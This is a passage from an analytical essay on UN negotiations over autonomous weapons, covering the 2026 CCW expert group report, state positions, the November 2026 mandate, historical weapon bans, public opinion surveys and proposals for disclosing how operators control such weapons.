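Whether control can be indirect matters more in practice. Italy told the same meeting that, under the report, people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If so, the commander's choice of target profile, box and time limit can count as control over the radar munition, and no operator has to watch the dive. This fits the accounts of Horowitz and Scharre and of Roorda, but not Asaro's demand for a considered human decision in every use of force. The report therefore leaves the main disagreement about the human role unresolved, though states now have a shared list of measures to debate.

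### What delegates cut

Several governments and campaigners said the group had weakened the text in its final days. The table compares the December draft with their accounts of the adopted report.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Accounts of the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that people cannot anticipate or limit | Use prohibited | Brazil: no recognition of this prohibition |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Human Rights Watch: reference removed |
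| Design and development | Covered along with use | Human Rights Watch: references removed |
| Changes by the weapon to its mission parameters | None of significance without human intervention | France: limits on such changes missing |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Required when changes have a significant impact | France: missing; the United States: no consensus yet |

Human Rights Watch also reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared. Brazil said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft uses none of these words, although under it users were expected to understand a weapon's capabilities and anticipate its effects. The ICRC noted in August that the July draft contained the explicit requirements. The group therefore removed a recent improvement, not something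 that had been in the text for three years.

The loss of an explicit traceability requirement still matters. Traceability means being able to reconstruct what a weapon did and why. The requirement would have given states a reason to demand a recording system before buying a weapon like the radar munition.

Omitting a prohibition from the report does not make the conduct lawful. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Panama stressed that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with existing obligations. The omission matters more for future negotiations, because supporters of a clear rule on unpredictable effects will have to win agreement on it again.

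Accounts differ on which law the report covers. According to Human Rights Watch, delegates narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The chair and Brazil described it as the international law applicable in armed conflict, which is broader than humanitarian law. Panama had argued during the debate, according to another United Nations transcript, that other branches of law also apply in war, including human rights law. Under either description, the requirement of control would not cover police use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

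### What the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC's August working paper, written before the final cuts, called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty but identified two serious gaps. The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted targets to military objects.

To fill the first gap, the ICRC proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It warned that police might use such weapons and that criminals or armed groups might acquire them. To fill the second gap, it proposed allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, since other targets are more likely to have become civilian again by the time of the strike.

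The radar munition would probably comply with both additions, because it is triggered by a radar signal rather than a person, and a military radar is military by nature. The truck's crew would be in danger, but the munition does not target them. The bus beside the truck would also remain in danger, so limits on where the munition searches would still be necessary. In November, the ICRC was still urging states to prohibit weapons that target people directly.

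### How governments read the result

Austria, which wanted a treaty, said the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the common understanding on the core elements "no minor feat". It opposed another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate.

Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion, but less consistently. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo their progress. After states weakened the text, the organisation still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Both judgements can be right if the main achievement was agreeing on a structure, because a treaty conference can restore a missing clause more easily than it can start from nothing.

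Türkiye supported the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations. In its view, "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has, including states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye. It added that the references to control and human judgement do not set a new standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

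Türkiye's statement does not bind the other parties, but it shows how a government could accept a paragraph requiring control and deny that the paragraph changed anything. On this view, a commander would have the same duties before and after the report, and the measures it lists would be advice on how to fulfil them.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted human control as an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but repeated that each state should choose the form of that control. It also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm war causes.

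The United States was more enthusiastic about the report. It praised the characterisation and the explanation of control and human judgement, and asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies. It suggested expert subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their practice to inform a future instrument. This approach would clarify existing law without necessarily adding to it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement in November.

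China welcomed the report and supported further work on rules within the convention. It wanted states to decide the next mandate by consensus, but did not say in its short statement whether the rules should be binding. That position fits its earlier proposal to prohibit a very narrow class of weapons. China could support a treaty that narrow without giving up any weapon its forces are likely to want.

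### Votes in the General Assembly

States have also voted on autonomous weapons each year in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority, so no single country can block them. The resolutions are not binding. In the First Committee, where all UN members deal with disarmament, 164 states voted in favour in 2023 and 161 in 2024. In 2025 it was 156, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, and in October 2026 it was 163. At most five states voted against in each of the first three years. The full Assembly votes separately, with 152 states in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024.

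Support was therefore already broad in 2023 and has hardly grown since, but what states were supporting changed. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Far fewer governments had committed to negotiating from the expert group's draft. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, counted 42 in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 in August 2026, and Human Rights Watch gave a total of 76 in September 2026, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are about 55% of the convention's 128 parties, which would be enough to win a vote but is far from consensus. The difference between 76 and 163 is not surprising, because a government can vote for a general resolution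 without being ready to negotiate over a particular draft.

### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November 2026. Campaigners wanted it to authorise a year of treaty negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

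States did not reach consensus on limiting autonomous weapons in talks at the United Nations. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, but Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays this account from *The Guardian*.

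The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties used a different verb, which Yeni Şafak translates as "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the result fell short of the binding instrument that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026.

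States have asked the group for progressively more. In 2021 it had to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 it had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it has to produce the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" in the current mandate guarantees little, since the 2021 mandate contained it too, and a government that objects to binding rules can still block them in 2028.

The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to start negotiations at once. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Neither the September report nor the November decision creates a new legal restriction, so the commander who wants to launch the radar munition still has to follow existing law and her own country's rules.

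### Should treaty supporters leave the consensus forum?

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, for example through the General Assembly or at a conference of willing states. Stop Killer Robots (2024) was already looking to the Assembly because it thought the CCW had stalled. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the CCW after the CCW's own rules on mines had disappointed many of them.

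The main reason to move negotiations out of the CCW is that its consensus rule lets the most reluctant government control the wording. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The rule can also weaken the texts that states adopt, as complaints about the September report suggest. A separate treaty could also cover police use and include states outside the CCW.

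Singapore made the best case for keeping the talks in their existing forum. It agreed that many would regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but argued that it would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons did not join. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate as much as Austria did, but warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions. India feared parallel sets of rules, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

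Russia's objection carries less weight than South Africa's, because a government that opposes new rules has an interest in keeping talks in the forum where it can block them. Singapore's objection is harder to answer. If the 76 states ready to negotiate adopted a treaty that prohibited launching the radar munition where civilians are present, their own commanders could no longer send it over the public road, but Russian and American commanders could. If they instead stayed in the CCW and accepted a text that allowed indirect control, every army might still be able to launch it.

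Leaving the Geneva talks would therefore protect some civilians whom a weak consensus text would not, provided that the states in the treaty have such weapons or would otherwise buy them. It could also put pressure on states outside the treaty, for instance if their allies refused to host the weapons. But the major military powers would have less reason to compromise in Geneva. How much this matters depends on whether they would ever have accepted a demanding standard there, and Russia's statements give little reason to think so.

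Governments could pursue an agreement without abandoning the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments inside the CCW, which might let states agree on a few firm prohibitions while leaving the details of human control to guidance. Panama suggested also exploring Article 8 of the convention, which governs amendments and new protocols. It proposed that, if the CCW's group of governmental experts received only another mandate for discussion, states should limit its meetings to five days a year.

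## Has practice overtaken public deliberation?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule, while armed forces have continued to buy and use weapons with autonomous functions. Practice is therefore ahead of deliberation in time, but Bode and Huelss make the stronger claim that practice also shapes what people later accept. One way to test this claim is to check whether established practice decided what happened to earlier weapons.

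### Lasers, mines and submarines

In their book, Bode and Huelss distinguish weapons that states regulated before full use from weapons that states regulated afterwards. Blinding lasers belong to the first group. According to Human Rights Watch, they were close to full-scale production when the parties to the CCW banned them. The parties adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

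The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover lasers that armed forces aim at optical equipment, even if someone loses their sight as a side effect, so armed forces could keep most of the lasers they wanted.

Anti-personnel mines had the opposite history: armies had laid them for decades before most states gave them up. The Vienna conference was also meant to strengthen the rules on mines, but SIPRI notes that it completed only the work on lasers. The parties tightened the mine rules in 1996 without agreeing on a ban, and supporters of a ban then negotiated the 1997 treaty outside the CCW. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* presents this as an example of regulation that came late. The example also shows that states can ban a weapon after long use. Mines had injured so many civilians,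 often years after a war, that many governments decided their military value did not justify the harm.

Submarine warfare is the best example of military practice overriding a public rule. Germany sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, and states responded with agreements in 1922, 1930 and 1936. With narrow exceptions, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first bringing the people on board to safety. Germany accepted the 1936 agreement, according to the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, reproduced on the history website PHDN.

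The rule broke down in the Second World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines and ram them if possible, which made the ships harder to distinguish from warships. Germany declared zones in which it also sank neutral ships. On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific fleet received an order to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* relays the historian Joel Holwitt's finding that the order came from an existing operational plan and not directly from President Roosevelt. If so, officers had planned to fight in a way the public rule prohibited.

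Dönitz's lawyers argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The tribunal replied that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass (PHDN). But it did not base Dönitz's sentence on violations of this rule, and cited similar British and American conduct. The rule remained law, though the judges were reluctant to punish one side for what both had done.

| Weapon | Order of events | Military value | Victims | Definition |
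|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Ban before wide use | Limited, since other lasers stayed legal | Hardly any yet | Narrow and fairly clear |
| Anti-personnel mines | Long use, then a ban | Moderate | Many, and highly visible | Fairly clear |
| Submarines against merchant ships | Use, then rules, then violation in war | Very high | Visible | Clear until merchant ships carried guns |
| Autonomous weapons | Some use, then talks | High | Hard to attribute to autonomy | Difficult, because it depends on what software can do |

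Military value seems to have mattered most. Submarine warfare also had visible victims, such as the roughly 1,200 people who died on the liner *Lusitania* in 1915. Their deaths helped create pressure for rules, but navies broke the rules once they thought they could lose the war by obeying them. Three cases are too few to separate the causes, though, and a weapon's value can change. For example, a navy that controls the sea has less need to sink merchant ships by surprise.

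Autonomous weapons resemble submarines in their military value and are harder to define than submarines, mines or blinding lasers. Campaigners also cannot point to victims as they did with mines, because a photograph of a destroyed bus does not show whether a person or software chose the target. A general ban is therefore unlikely to repeat the success of the laser protocol. A narrow rule, such as one against weapons that target people, is more likely to succeed because armed forces could accept it and keep their missile defences.

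### Influence in both directions

The laser ban is also good evidence that public argument can change military policy. The military analyst William Arkin (1995) describes in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* how the United States abandoned a 22-year-old policy that allowed laser weapons on the battlefield. He attributes the reversal to intervention at the highest level of the Clinton administration. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had campaigned against the weapons, so their arguments probably influenced those officials, although the order of events alone does not prove it.

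The Pentagon issued its 2012 directive two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, too soon to have written and approved such a policy in response.

Campaigners put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, and Bode and Huelss say the talks exist entirely because of the campaigners' lobbying. But it is much harder to find an autonomous weapon that a government redesigned or withdrew because of those talks.

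There is more direct evidence of practice influencing the talks. Some delegations argued that the discussion should cover only "fully autonomous" weapons and leave out "legacy" systems, such as existing air defences, which they presented as acceptable. Bode and Huelss also describe a Swedish presentation from August 2018 that showed an anti-tank warhead with an autonomous trigger in an empty desert. They argue that such pictures make autonomy look appropriate by leaving out the towns where much modern fighting takes place.

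Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, go further, arguing that Chinese, Russian and American practices in developing these weapons have made UN regulation less likely. This may be true, but the same military ambitions could explain both the weapons programmes and the resistance to rules, since a government that wants autonomous weapons has a reason to oppose a ban before it has built any.

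Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing governments that have similar ambitions but differ in whether they already operate such weapons. Records of how delegations drafted their positions would help even more, especially if they showed that officials had changed a definition because it would have covered a weapon already in service.

### A naval officer's objections

Jason Highley, a commander in the US Navy, reviewed Bode and Huelss's 2022 book for a journal of Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. He praised its account of how norms emerge but found that it only asserted many of the links between military procedure and public norms. He also thought it had not shown that norms formed without public debate are dangerous.

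Highley's main complaint, about air defence, is that human failure was a root cause of all five accidents in the book, so they reveal little about autonomy and may even support the case for it. He also objects that the book ignores the far more numerous successes. He adds that Aegis in automatic mode does only what people have prescribed, that the crew can leave that mode at any time, and that the system can produce a clear explanation of its actions.

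Bode and Huelss make a good case that such accidents usually result from the way people and machines work together. For example, human error is at most half the explanation for the loss of the British Tornado, because the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft before the crew fired.

They can also answer the point about successes, at least in part. Their theory is about how a way of working becomes acceptable, and a long record of success is a likely reason for people to stop questioning it. But the book also claims that the result is harmful, and successes matter to that claim because nobody can judge the danger without knowing the total number of engagements. Five accidents in a few hundred engagements would be alarming, but the same number in many thousands might compare well with what people would do alone. The comparison would also have to include the attacks that the systems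 stopped.

Highley thinks the public had decades to object if control really was declining. But perhaps few people outside the armed forces knew how crews worked.

The evidence on the links has improved since Highley wrote. The exclusion of legacy systems and Bode's 2023 study of the UN talks both show that existing weapons enter the diplomatic argument. Neither shows that those weapons changed what any government was willing to accept, so Highley's criticism still applies to the causal claim.

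### Are norms made by practitioners worse?

Highley also objects that the book treats norms as less legitimate if they come from military practice. There is a reasonable case for such norms. An instructor who has watched hundreds of drills may know that operators need 15 seconds to recognise a bus, while a diplomat would have to guess. Armed forces can test a procedure and replace it if it fails. Crews may also ignore a negotiated rule that they consider suicidal, as some submariners considered the duty to rescue.

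Bode herself now works with practitioners. In January 2026 the Center for War Studies (2026) published best practices from her project on governing military AI "from the bottom up". Her objection is therefore to practitioners deciding alone and out of public view, not to their having a say.

Secrecy is a problem because outsiders cannot correct a mistake they don't know about. Self-interest makes the problem worse. Governments expect an army to win and to protect its own soldiers, so the army has a reason to accept more risk to foreign civilians than those civilians would accept for themselves.

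This can happen in choices that look purely technical. Bode and colleagues point out that a broad target profile can reduce the number of real targets a weapon misses but also takes in objects nobody intended to attack. If engineers broaden the profile of the radar munition, they shift some risk from their own air force to people on the road, and they may record the change as an improvement in the detection rate.

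The passengers on the bus have no say in that choice. A debate in the attacking country's parliament would not give them a say either, because they don't vote there. International negotiations at least include their government, though it may not represent them well.

Practitioners are therefore well placed to work out how to meet a standard, but they have a weaker claim to decide how much risk civilians should bear. These questions are hard to separate, and the operator's nine seconds to abort a dive involve both.

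### What the public accepts

Opinion surveys offer some evidence of whether military practice has moved beyond what people would approve. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos questioned members of its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

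In every country, the least popular use was an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The table gives average answers from four of the countries. The last column shows agreement, on the same 1-to-7 scale, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

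| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

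People agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone, yet on average they did not reject a system that does so. The wording may explain part of this apparent inconsistency, because the question about the system described it as defensive and mentioned no civilians. People may also support a general principle without applying it to every case, as the campaign for a treaty did when it accepted the Phalanx gun.

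People's views of AI in general were the best predictor of their support. Each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for its military uses. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall, but in a further analysis it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system. Bode and Huelss reject the prediction that people will accept autonomous weapons as AI becomes familiar, and cite the backlash against facial recognition. The survey cannot show whether they are right, because it measured opinions only once and asked about benefits, not familiarity.

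The results weaken the idea that armed forces have adopted uses of AI that the public would clearly reject. They provide much less evidence about the standards of control that matter in practice. Respondents who approved of AI identifying targets did not learn whether an officer would check each one for 20 seconds or for half an hour. About a third of the French respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues note that their sample leaves out people in active conflict zones such as Ukraine, who have the most direct experience of these weapons.

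### What would bring the public back in?

Governments could publish summaries of their weapon reviews. This would add little work, since Additional Protocol I already requires the reviews. A useful summary would describe what the operator can see and do, how much time they have, and the conditions in which testers tried the weapon. It could leave out the details of the target profile, because those would help an enemy build decoys.

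A legal review assesses whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether the public would consider the human role sufficient. It also comes late in the purchasing process. Publishing the review would let outsiders criticise its reasoning, but probably would not stop many purchases.

Parliamentary approval would let elected representatives refuse what the ministry proposes, though members of a governing party may approve all of it. It would work best for a few large decisions, such as buying the first weapon that can attack without an operator's approval. Parliaments could not vote on every software update, but they could require a new vote whenever changes since the original approval had together reduced the operator's decision time by, say, a quarter.

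Disclosure during procurement would come earliest, while the human role is still easy to change. For the radar munition with a video link, the army would have to publish how many munitions one operator supervises, how long the operator has to abort, and what the munition does if the link fails. A member of parliament would learn more from these three facts than from an assurance of "meaningful human control". An enemy could also use them, for example by sending more targets at once than one operator can handle, so the army might have to give some exact figures to a parliamentary committee in private.

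Disclosure is probably the best place to start, because the other two remedies depend on someone outside the armed forces knowing what the operator does. A contract describes only the operator's intended role, so armed forces would also have to report how crews use the weapon after delivery, including how often they approve attacks without a full check.

War would strain these arrangements, as it strained the submarine rules. Governments will want an emergency exception and may ignore a rule without one. They could let commanders reduce the human role in an emergency but require them to report the change to parliament within a month. The change would expire after six months unless parliament renewed it, so the armed forces could not make it permanent on their own.
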